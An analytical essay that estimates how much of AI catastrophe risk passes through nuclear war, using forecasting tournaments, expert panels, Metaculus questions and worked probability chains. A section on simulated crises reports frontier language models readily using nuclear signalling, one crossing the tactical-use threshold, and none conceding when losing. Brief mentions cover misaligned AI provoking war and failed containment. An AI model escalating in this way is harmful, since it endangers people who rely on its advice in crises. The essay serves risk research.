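"Weapons and cyberattacks" ranked near the top. On average, the experts gave it a 21% chance of catastrophic harm without new precautions (95% confidence interval about 15% to 27.5%) and a 12% chance with them. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included it, more than chose any other risk.

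The 21% is for a category that covers people who use AI to write malware, to develop or improve weapons, or to use weapons for mass harm, so it is not an estimate of nuclear risk. The definition lists nuclear weapons alongside autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and high-explosive ones, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a breakdown. They published five expert comments on the category, chosen partly for being representative. Most are about cyberattacks, and none mentions nuclear weapons.

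The threshold for catastrophe was also far lower than the one used here. More than a million deaths qualified, whereas the 10% rule requires over 800 million. A financial loss above $100 billion qualified even if nobody died, and so did vast damage to society. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples of such damage. One expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already do more than enough economic damage each year to count as catastrophic. An expert who reasoned this way could put the probability of catastrophe close to 100%, whatever they thought about the risk of war.

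Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The different thresholds explain part of the gap, and the choice of participants may explain some of it too, since specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

AI could also lead to nuclear war in ways that fall under several of the other 23 categories. A false alarm from an unreliable warning system fits best under "lack of capability or robustness". A misaligned AI that provokes a war belongs under AI pursuing its own goals. A race between states to build AGI comes under "competitive dynamics", although its definition is mainly about the release of unsafe systems. The nuclear share of "weapons and cyberattacks", even if known exactly, would therefore leave out part of *s*.

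Dividing 21% by the total for all 24 risks would not give a meaningful share, because the total is not a probability. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new precautions are taken, and the other six more than 5%, so the total is above 210%. It exceeds 100% because the categories overlap and several catastrophes could happen in the same five years. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, which fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

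The right denominator would be the probability of at least one catastrophe, which the experts never estimated. If the same events accounted for all 24 risks, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest-rated risk. If the risks were independent, it would be at least 89%. Saeri and colleagues say that the outcomes are probably correlated, which would make the true figure lower than if the risks were independent, but it isn't clear how much lower.

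### The question nobody has put to experts

No published survey appears to have asked for *s*. Clarke and colleagues came closest, but they asked about existential catastrophes and offered no nuclear option. The summit's organisers asked for an unconditional estimate of total risk. Experts in the Delphi study rated each risk separately and at a much lower threshold.

A short follow-up to the 2020 survey would have supplied most of what is missing by asking each respondent for the nuclear fraction for war and for each of the other options. Their answers would have replaced the invented column in the table. Nuclear specialists would need to answer too, because all three surveys went mainly to people who work on AI or existential risk. Career experts on nuclear command might give very different fractions, especially for false alarms and for wars that start over AI.

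## Setting limits from separate forecasts of AI and nuclear catastrophe

Even without a survey that asks for the nuclear share, separate forecasts of AI risk and nuclear risk limit how large it can be. In a school where 30 pupils play chess and 10 play the violin, no more than 10 can do both, so at most a third of the chess players are violinists. In the same way, a catastrophe that is both AI-caused and nuclear can't be more likely than a nuclear catastrophe of any origin. Dividing both probabilities by the probability of an AI catastrophe gives a ceiling:

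*s* ≤ P(nuclear catastrophe) / P(AI catastrophe)

The nuclear share reaches this ceiling only if AI causes every nuclear catastrophe, so that the reverse share *r* is 100%. If a nuclear catastrophe is more likely than an AI catastrophe, the ratio is above one and sets no limit, because a share can't exceed 100% anyway.

### The tournament forecasts

The 2022 tournament suits this calculation because its organisers used the same thresholds and dates for both risks and worded the questions so that one event could count as both an AI and a nuclear catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar's post reverses these numbers, but its table has 88 superforecasters answering. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised them, and the published medians come from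 the final stage. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Accuracy is hard to reward when the answer won't be known until 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher if they predicted well. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. The ceilings therefore have to be worked out separately for each group.

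| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The 88 superforecasters answered the questions on both AI and nuclear risk. In the expert column, 29 or 30 AI specialists gave the AI figures and a different group of 13 nuclear specialists gave the nuclear ones.

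The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, according to the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that community takes a strong interest in AI risk. If this selection raised the experts' AI forecasts more than their nuclear ones, it lowered their ceiling on *s*.

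### What the medians allow

For extinction, the forecasts imply that at most about a fifth of the risk from AI runs through nuclear weapons. The experts' median forecasts are a 3% chance of extinction from AI and a 0.55% chance from nuclear weapons. Even if AI caused every nuclear extinction, those cases would make up only 18% of the AI risk. The superforecasters' medians, 0.38% and 0.074%, give a limit of 19%.

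The closeness of the two results is weaker support than it seems. The experts' estimate of the risk of AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for nuclear extinction was about seven times as high, so most of the disagreement cancels when one estimate is divided by the other. Two groups whose estimates of both risks differ by the same factor will get the same ceiling, whatever they believe about the connection between AI and nuclear war.

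The experts' median forecasts were 8% for a nuclear catastrophe and 12% for an AI catastrophe, so at most 67% of the AI risk (8 divided by 12) can run through nuclear weapons, which rules out little. The superforecasters' medians set no upper limit on this share, because the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe (4%) almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (2.13%). Their forecasts do imply that AI can be behind at most 53% of the nuclear risk (2.13 divided by 4).

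The same division for earlier dates gives different limits. These are calculations from the published medians, not forecasts that anyone made:

| Ceiling on *s* | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | none | none | none |
| Catastrophe, experts | none | 68% | 67% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | none | 33% | 19% |
| Extinction, experts | none | 11% | 18% |

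The forecasts for 2030 put no limit on *s*, because both groups thought AI had little time to become dangerous by then, whereas nuclear arsenals already existed. The superforecasters gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.01% and nuclear catastrophe 0.5%. If both forecasts are right, AI can account for at most one-fiftieth of the risk of nuclear catastrophe in that period. Anyone who thinks AI already adds noticeably to the nuclear danger has to reject at least one of them.

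Estimates from outside the tournament give one extinction ceiling close to these and another far below them. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey, which Hadshar and the institute both cite, put extinction by 2100 at 5% from superintelligent AI and 1% from nuclear wars, which gives a ceiling of 20%. Ord put existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, which gives a ceiling of 1%. Ord's two figures have the advantage of coming from one person, but the ceiling applies only if his nuclear figure includes wars that AI starts.

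### Whether the nuclear forecasts include AI

The tournament's ceilings depend on the same condition. The nuclear question's wording covered wars that AI starts, but many participants seem to have based their forecasts on a historical record without AI.

The institute's staff read the teams' written reasons for their forecasts. The most common base rate for nuclear catastrophe was zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some participants instead counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two in 77 years. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some participants listed the near misses of the Cold War and guessed how likely each had been to end in nuclear war. Others considered particular scenarios, most often Russian use of nuclear weapons after a defeat in Ukraine.

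These methods include AI only if the forecaster deliberately adds it. A participant who left AI out was forecasting only the nuclear wars that would happen without it. In that case, the full nuclear risk and the ceiling would both be higher than the published figure.

The extinction figures depend heavily on views about nuclear winter. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Participants also disagreed about who would survive. A war between great powers would probably hit the northern hemisphere harder, and people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic are unlikely targets. The experts' median for nuclear catastrophe was only twice the superforecasters', but their median for nuclear extinction was more than seven times as high. The institute suggests that the groups may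 have disagreed more about winter than about war. The extinction ceiling therefore depends partly on judgments about nuclear winter and survival, which have little to do with AI. A superforecaster who kept the median AI figure but thought nuclear extinction six times as likely as the median would get no ceiling from the two forecasts.

The answer format also affects estimates of very small probabilities. When the organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds (one in so many) gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A reader of the announcement asked whether the experts' figures might have the same problem. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that it had probably affected the tournament's participants less. The ratio between the AI and nuclear answers would stay the same if the format shifted both by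 the same factor, but it may not have.

### Whether the totals force an overlap

Forecasts of the total risk can sometimes set a floor. If the AI risk and the nuclear risk add up to more than the total, some futures must contain both kinds of catastrophe:

P(both) ≥ P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(any cause)

The superforecasters' medians for AI and nuclear catastrophe add up to 6.13%, below their total of 9.05% for catastrophe from all causes. The experts' medians add up to 20%, the same as their total. For extinction, the sums are about 0.45% against a total of 1% for superforecasters, and about 3.55% against 6% for experts. None of the four sums exceeds its total, so the figures don't require any overlap between AI and nuclear risk. They are all consistent with none of the AI risk running through nuclear weapons.

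The experts' catastrophe figures nearly require some overlap, though. Without any, AI and nuclear weapons would account for the entire 20%, leaving nothing for natural pandemics or other causes. Suppose catastrophes that involve neither AI nor nuclear weapons account for 3 percentage points. The AI and nuclear risks, which add up to 20 points, would then have to overlap by at least 3 points to fit within the remaining 17. Dividing that overlap by the AI risk of 12% would suggest that *s* is at least 25%.

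That conclusion would be unreliable because the AI and nuclear medians come from different specialists, and the total probably comes from a mixture of fields. The formula also counts futures with two unconnected catastrophes, which don't belong in the nuclear share. Counting these futures isn't a problem when setting a ceiling, because it can only make the ceiling higher.

### When medians do not fit together

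Dividing one median by another can mislead even when the same people gave both forecasts. Take three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | Ceiling on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | none |
| B | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Median forecast | 2% | 4% | |

Two of the three forecasters hold views that limit *s* to 50%, but the median forecasts give no ceiling because the nuclear median (4%) is higher than the AI median (2%). This happens because the medians come from different people, with A supplying the nuclear median and B the AI median. Calculating the ceiling for each person and then taking the median of the ceilings avoids this problem.

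That isn't possible for the tournament's expert column, even in principle, because the 12% came from AI specialists and the 8% from a different group, the nuclear specialists. The nuclear specialists may have assumed that AI would stay much as it was in 2022, while the AI specialists may have assumed it would transform the world within decades.

The institute also published nuclear forecasts from specialists in other fields and from generalists in existential risk, which allow a rough test of how much the choice of experts matters. These groups put the probability of nuclear catastrophe at 8% and 7.24%, so the ceiling stays close to 67%. They put the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.19% and 0.7%. Dividing these by the AI specialists' 3% gives a ceiling of 6% for the other specialists and 23% for the generalists, compared with 18% for the nuclear specialists.

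The AI figure can vary just as much. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. If their nuclear figure were the same as the full group's, 0.074%, the ceiling would rise from 19% to 84%. Their nuclear figure was probably lower, because participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates for every risk. Still, careful superforecasters clearly would not all accept 19% as a firm limit.

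### From the reverse share to the nuclear share

A ceiling assumes that AI causes every nuclear catastrophe, which hardly anyone believes. Someone who thinks the reverse share, *r*, is lower can estimate *s* by multiplying *r* by the ratio of nuclear risk to AI risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes a quarter of nuclear catastrophes. The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were 4% for nuclear catastrophe and 2.13% for AI catastrophe. A quarter of the nuclear risk is 1 percentage point, or 47% of the AI risk. The experts' medians were 8% and 12%, so a quarter of the nuclear risk is 2 percentage points, or 17% of the AI risk.

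The same opinion about how nuclear wars start gives a nuclear share almost three times as large for superforecasters as for experts, because the experts' forecast of AI catastrophe is much higher.

For extinction, setting *r* to a quarter gives about 5% for both groups. But AI might cause a different fraction of nuclear extinctions than of nuclear catastrophes, for instance if it mainly starts unusually large wars, so there is no strong reason to use the same *r* for both.

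The 47% is surprisingly high, since it leaves only 1.13 percentage points of AI catastrophe risk for engineered disease, loss of control and all other non-nuclear routes combined. A superforecaster who finds that implausible might conclude that AI causes much less than a quarter of nuclear catastrophes. If AI causes 5% of them, *s* falls to 9%.

But the participants may also have left AI-caused nuclear catastrophes out of one forecast or both, and then the formula needs a correction. If they left them out of the AI forecast, the estimator should add the missing percentage point to the denominator, which raises the AI risk from 2.13% to 3.13%. If they left them out of the nuclear forecast, the 4% covers only the three-quarters of nuclear catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. The full nuclear risk is then 5.33%, and AI causes 1.33 percentage points of it. The table gives the result for each combination,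 with *r* still at a quarter.

| What the forecasters included | *s*, superforecasters | *s*, experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused nuclear wars in both forecasts | 47% | 17% |
| In the nuclear forecast only | 32% | 14% |
| In the AI forecast only | 63% | 22% |
| In neither forecast | 38% | 18% |

The experts' result stays between 14% and 22% however they read the questions, but the superforecasters' result can double depending on how they read them. A fixed *r* would be of little use in the superforecasters' case without a follow-up question about what each forecast covered.

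### Newer forecasts from an expert panel

The tournament's figures are four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. This wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the same 10% threshold for catastrophe as the tournament.

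The organisers asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15% with rapid progress.

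The institute also divided each respondent's AI figure by the same respondent's total, which avoids the problem of dividing one median by another. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

These percentages are AI's share of all catastrophes, not the nuclear share of AI catastrophes. They can't be used to set an upper limit on *s* without a nuclear forecast made under the same assumptions. Using one from the tournament would be a mistake, because the 2022 forecasters did not assume rapid progress. The nuclear specialists' 8% plus the panel's 10% for AI is 3 points more than the panel's total of 15%, which would imply that at least 30% of AI catastrophes are nuclear. Using the superforecasters' 4% instead would imply no minimum.

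Combined with an assumption about *r*, the panel's figures put an upper limit on *s*. With rapid progress, subtracting the 10% risk of AI-caused catastrophe from the 15% total leaves about 5 percentage points for catastrophes that AI doesn't cause (ignoring futures with two separate catastrophes). If all 5 points are nuclear, which is the extreme case, and AI causes a quarter of nuclear catastrophes, the full nuclear risk is 6.7%. AI causes 1.7 points of that, so *s* is about 17%. If some of the 5 points belong to pandemics or other causes, *s* is lower. If AI causes half of nuclear catastrophes, *s* could be as high as 50%.

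If progress is slow, a 2% AI risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total near 7%, of which about 5 points again come from causes other than AI. On the same extreme assumptions, with *r* at a quarter, the nuclear share, *s*, could reach almost 80%. The share can therefore be much larger when progress is slow, because there are few other AI dangers. Rapid progress might also raise *r*, which would offset part of the difference.

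#### Is AI part of every pathway?

In their written reasons, the experts who attributed a high share of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave AI a lower share rejected this argument and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

This dispute is largely about the reverse share. Suppose two experts agree that the total risk is 15% and that nuclear weapons account for 4 points of it, but disagree about how much of it AI would cause. One believes that AI will be involved in every catastrophe and counts all 15 points as AI-caused, so *r* is 100% and *s* is 4 divided by 15, or 27%. The other counts 10 points as AI-caused and thinks that AI has no part in the nuclear wars, so both shares are zero.

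The entanglement argument is weaker under the but-for test because AI can be present in a nuclear war without causing it. By 2050 every army may use AI for logistics, so any nuclear war would involve AI, much as it would involve electricity today. Such a war could still start over territory, as many wars have without software contributing.

The wording of the question could also have raised or lowered the answers. The institute's summary describes the catastrophe in one place as "directly caused by AI" and in another as "AI-related". A preventive war over a rival's data centre is related to AI, but few people would call it directly caused by AI. A launch after a false alarm might not count either, if "directly" excludes cases where a human makes the final decision. Respondents who took the narrow reading would have left out several nuclear routes, which would make the 10% too low as a denominator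 for *s*.

In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks to cause such an event, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. But forecasts of military accidents that kill 50 people are weak evidence about wars that kill 800 million.

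### Metaculus questions that name one cause

Metaculus appears to offer a shortcut, since its users forecast the causes of a catastrophe directly. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) supposes that the human population falls by at least 10% within five years and asks, in separate questions, whether the cause will be AI, nuclear war or something else. The forecast for an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" was 28% in August 2025, with a displayed range of 13% to 54%, and had fallen to 25% by June 2026. The forecast for nuclear war was 22% in June 2025, with a range of 12% to 38%.

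Dividing 22 by 28 gives a ceiling of 79%, but this may be meaningless. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of forecasts from several platforms, quotes the AI question's criterion, which requires the catastrophe to result "principally" from the deployment of AI systems. A catastrophe can have many but-for causes but could hardly have two principal ones. If the nuclear question works the same way, the series follows something close to the single-cause rule, and *s* is zero by definition.

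Not every forecaster will have read the criterion carefully, and some may have answered whether AI would be involved. The forecasts for all seven causes in the series once added up to 132%, but this may reflect differences in who answered each question rather than an allowance for overlap. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, warns that forecasts on related Metaculus questions can be inconsistent because different users answer each one. The AI question had 410 forecasters in August 2025, and the nuclear question had 272 in June 2025.

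That post also gives estimates that weight forecasters by their track records. In September 2023, these were 6.16% for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 2.86% for nuclear catastrophe, which gives a ceiling of 46% on *s*. For near-extinction, a fall in population of at least 95% within 25 years, they were 3.39% and 0.06%, which gives a ceiling of about 2%. The June 2022 estimates would have given ceilings of 61% and 4%. But if the questions allow only one principal cause, the 2.86% excludes nuclear wars that count as AI failures, and dividing it by 6.16% sets no valid limit on *s*.

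Another Metaculus question, about the population falling below 5,000, avoids this difficulty. Its fine print applies to AI the same but-for test that the tournament's organisers applied to nuclear weapons, so an AI-started nuclear war that ended humanity would count. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports a forecast of 2% for this question. To turn that forecast into a ceiling, an estimator would need a nuclear forecast with the same threshold and test. The Ragnarök series doesn't provide one, because it uses a 95% threshold and attributes each catastrophe to a single cause.

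## Estimating a nuclear route from its chain of events

Separate forecasts of AI and nuclear risk can put limits on the nuclear share, but they leave out how the war would happen. An estimator can also describe one nuclear route as a chain of events, give each event a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The result covers only that route. Adding the results for the other routes gives an estimate of P(both), the numerator of the fraction that defines *s*.

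### Multiplying links and adding routes

Each link needs a conditional probability, which assumes that all the earlier links have already happened. For three events:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The probability of each link in the chain should assume that the earlier links have happened. If a traveller's train is late on 20% of days, and on those days she misses her connecting ferry half the time, the chance of both is 10%. She may miss the ferry on only 12% of days overall, but that is the wrong figure for the second link because it includes days when the train was on time. The same mistake is easy to make about war, because nuclear use is very unlikely in an ordinary year but much more likely in a year when two nuclear states are already fighting each other.

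Adding routes is harder, because one war can belong to two of them. Two states might fight over a race to build AGI, and a faulty AI warning might then turn that war nuclear. If the race route has a probability of 0.2%, the false-alarm route 0.15%, and wars that fit both 0.05%, the total is 0.3% and not 0.35%:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The overlap is a single war that fits both descriptions, so multiplying 0.2% by 0.15% greatly understates it. That product is the chance of two unrelated wars. An estimator can avoid estimating overlaps by defining the routes so that they exclude each other, for instance by classifying each war by the earliest event in it that AI caused. The war above then belongs to the race route, and the false-alarm route shrinks to 0.1%.

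### Published pathway models

Engineers draw such chains as fault trees, with the outcome at the top and the events that could produce it branching out below. An AND gate means all the events under it must happen, and an OR gate means at least one must. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree has six conditions that must all hold. Such an AI must be possible through self-improvement, someone must build the first version, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make its goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting.

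The tree contains no probabilities. Each condition is either true or false, because Barrett and Baum thought rigorous numbers would need far more research, which they left to future work. At two points they did not know which gate to draw. A failure of goal safety before the AI starts improving itself might require all four types of safety measure to fail, or just one. If each type had an independent 50% chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of overall failure would be 6% if all four had to fail and 94% if one failure was enough. A model's structure can therefore matter more than any number in it. The tree also ends with a superintelligence causing a catastrophe and does not branch by weapon, so even a complete set of numbers would not give the share of risk that runs through nuclear weapons.

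Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities either in their failure-mode analysis, but they warn that if a model multiplies an AI's capability, autonomy, access and persistence, a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. An AI that acts once and then stops running can still do lasting damage, so a factor belongs in a chain only if the route is impossible without it. Their own formula is an accounting identity in which the probability of an existential outcome equals the probability of one that comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe plus the probability of one that comes without. The two parts can't overlap, even if the same mechanisms contribute to both.

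Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, come closer to a nuclear route. They examine how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could lead great powers to fight each other as AI advances. One of their models multiplies four factors: the rate of smaller wars, the share in which great powers join on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of those that nobody manages to calm. The product is a rate because the first factor is a rate, although they label it a conditional probability. Another model multiplies the existing rate of great-power crises by an instability effect, where 1.0 means smaller wars make no difference.

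Kempkey and colleagues judge only which way AI would move the factors in both models, without assigning numbers. In the proxy-war pathway, they think involvement and escalation are somewhat likely to rise and de-escalation somewhat likely to weaken, though the total effect may be small. They also suggest that involvement and escalation may partly offset each other, since a great power that becomes more deeply involved tends to build in more deniability, which restrains escalation. Anyone who adds numbers should therefore reconsider one factor when raising the other. They warn that assessing each pathway separately misses cases where pathways reinforce each other, and may count some risk twice where one cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities, drives several pathways.

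A fourth work, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), draws step-by-step pathways for six risks, including geopolitical ones. Chin chose the term "risk pathway modeling" to make clear that the aim is to map pathways, not quantify them. The paper groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones, and its worked example for that category is biological.

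### A worked chain

None of these models gives a number for a nuclear route, so the chain below uses invented ones. It traces a crisis between nuclear-armed states and covers the period up to 2100, to match the tournament's forecasts.

| Link | Probability, given the earlier links | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis occurs in which AI matters | 30% | 30% |
| A state uses a nuclear weapon | 10% | 3% |
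| The war grows into a large exchange | 25% | 0.75% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 40% | 0.3% |
| The catastrophe would not have happened but for AI | 50% | 0.15% |

The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, so the nuclear route's 0.15% is about 7% of the AI risk. The experts put the AI risk at 12%, which makes the same route about 1% of it.

The last link removes the catastrophes that would have happened without AI. Leaving it out would double the result.

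The first link implicitly assumes at most one such crisis in the century. Given a crisis, the remaining links imply a 0.5% chance of an AI-caused nuclear catastrophe. Someone who expects three such crises, each with that chance, should put the total near 1.5%, which is ten times the figure in the table and 70% of the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk. For a long period, the expected number of crises is a better starting point than the chance of having one.

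#### How the errors combine

Nobody could defend any of the five figures to within a few percentage points. Suppose the typical error in each is a factor of two, so that 10% could easily be 5% or 20%. If the errors are independent, some figures will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

Each of the five links is typically off by a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the product is typically off by √5, or about 2.24, doublings, which is a factor of about 4.7. That gives a range from 0.03% to 0.7%, or from 1.5% to 33% of the superforecasters' AI risk.

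The errors may not be independent. Someone who underestimates states' restraint will probably overestimate the chances of both nuclear use and escalation. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the typical error in the product rises to a factor of about 15. If the five figures are all double or all half what they should be, the product is off by a factor of 32.

Even perfect knowledge of one of the five links would reduce the typical error only from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 4. Research on a single link would help more if that link were far more uncertain than the rest, as nuclear use may be.

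### Evidence on escalation

The most detailed evidence on the middle links comes from a pilot study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Its researchers held three one-day workshops in 2024 on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including expert forecasters, nuclear policy specialists and country specialists. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

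Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate through five thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also add probabilities that a crisis would skip thresholds. The researchers then calculated where each crisis was likely to stop.

The estimates differed enormously. The table gives their range for nuclear use of any kind, excluding the highest and lowest 15%.

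| Crisis with | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 0.7% | 20% |
| Russia | 0.01% | 5% |
| China | 0.000001% | 2% |

The estimates for a nuclear attack on a US state in one of the China scenarios differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Small disagreements about each step account for some of this spread. The Carnegie Endowment points out that five steps at 10% each give one chance in 100,000, while five at 1% each give one in ten billion. Nuclear specialists and forecasters did not differ systematically, so choosing a different kind of expert would not have resolved the disagreement.

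Only the North Korean range includes the worked chain's 10% for nuclear use. The Russian range runs from about 1/22 of its geometric midpoint to about 22 times that midpoint. If the second link were that uncertain and the other four were each still accurate to within a factor of two, the product would typically be off by a factor of 30.

Intelligence agencies have given much higher figures for particular crises. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50% chance of Russian tactical nuclear use if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. That estimate assumed a specific and very bad situation, so it belongs much later in a chain of events than the step "a crisis occurs".

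Other forecasts suggest that the chain assumes too few crises. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) gives a baseline risk of 1.3% for nuclear conflict between the two countries through 2030. If each five-year period carried the same risk, the total by 2100 would be about 18% for that pair alone. The first two links of the worked chain multiply to only 3% for all pairs of states. The gap could equally mean that AI will matter in few of these crises or that 30% is too low for the first link. Including the third link reduces the product to 0.75%, whereas the experts surveyed for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* gave a median of 5% for nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045, whether or not AI is involved.

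These probabilities are hard to estimate from history. Kempkey and colleagues count dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War, none of which led to direct war between the superpowers. If "dozens" means 40, and the wars were alike and independent, the risk of direct war could still have been as high as about 7% per proxy war (at 95% confidence). Kempkey and colleagues argue that the record reflects successful management of constant danger. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and people had to assess each one before ruling it out. If AI leaves less time for that assessment, that success may not continue.

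Workshop participants were fairly optimistic about the third link, whether limited use grows into a large exchange. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war would most probably stop at regional use by the adversary, with American use less likely and an attack on a US state least likely. The least likely of three outcomes must have a probability below one-third, so the chain's 25% fits this majority view, though it is near the upper limit.

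The probabilities in the chain have to share the same definition of nuclear use, however. Carnegie's researchers counted any nuclear explosion outside a state's own territory as use, including a test over the sea, and participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely first step. Few such explosions would lead to a large exchange. Their top threshold was also low, since a single weapon over Alaska would meet it. Combining the chance of use under this broad definition with the chance of escalation given by people who are picturing a strike on a city will overestimate the risk.

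The fourth link depends on the size of the exchange and on nuclear winter. The National Academies did not assign an outcome to any of their war scenarios, so no published estimate supports the 40%.

### Language models in simulated crises

The first and last links concern AI itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a collaboration with Metaculus, asked professional forecasters some relevant questions, including whether the United States or China would have an artificial neural network in its nuclear command, control and communications systems before 2028. A yes would make the first link more plausible, but a network that only schedules maintenance could also count, and it would play no part in a crisis.

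Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a nuclear crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated crises between frontier models. Each move had a score on an escalation ladder, where 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 tactical nuclear use, 850 a strategic nuclear threat and 1,000 strategic nuclear war.

All the models engaged in nuclear signalling, but they differed sharply in how readily they used the weapons. They crossed the tactical threshold less often than they threatened to, and strategic war was rare. In scenarios without a fixed end, one model crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and never used strategic weapons. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

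OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in another, but a random escalation then raised both to full strategic war (1,000). Random escalation is a reasonable way to represent accidents in war, but it means that the number of strategic wars depends on the game's rules as well as the models' choices.

It would be a mistake to use the 17% as the probability of the second link. The model was playing a national leader in a crisis that researchers had written to be dangerous, whereas analysts assume that AI now has mainly support functions in nuclear command. Results from one model also may not hold for its successor. The tests are more informative about the narrower danger that a leader under pressure asks a model for advice and the model rarely suggests backing down.

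They also lack a comparison with people. The last link, whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI, depends on what human decision-makers would have done in the same crisis. A 2024 paper by Lamparth and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), compared expert humans with language models in wargames. An even more relevant test would run the same crisis with and without a model advising the officials.

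### Whether long chains give estimates that are too low

Critics of this method complain that an analyst who wants a low estimate can make any outcome look improbable by listing enough steps. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%.

The arithmetic is sound if each probability is conditional on all the earlier events. Splitting a link in two then leaves the product unchanged, because the two new probabilities multiply to the old one. But people often update too little as they move along the chain. By the time a state has used a nuclear weapon, diplomacy has failed, leaders have accepted an extraordinary risk and communications may be damaged. Someone who still imagines a fairly normal government at the next link will set its probability too low, and will repeat the mistake at every link after that.

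A chain also gives too low an estimate when it includes steps that events could skip. Carnegie's participants could add paths that skipped steps. On average, a participant's most likely path to an attack on a US state accounted for 70% to 75% of the probability they gave that outcome, so a chain that followed only that path would have missed the other 25% to 30%. It could have missed far more of another participant's probability, because participants disagreed about which path was most likely and named at least five different ones in every scenario.

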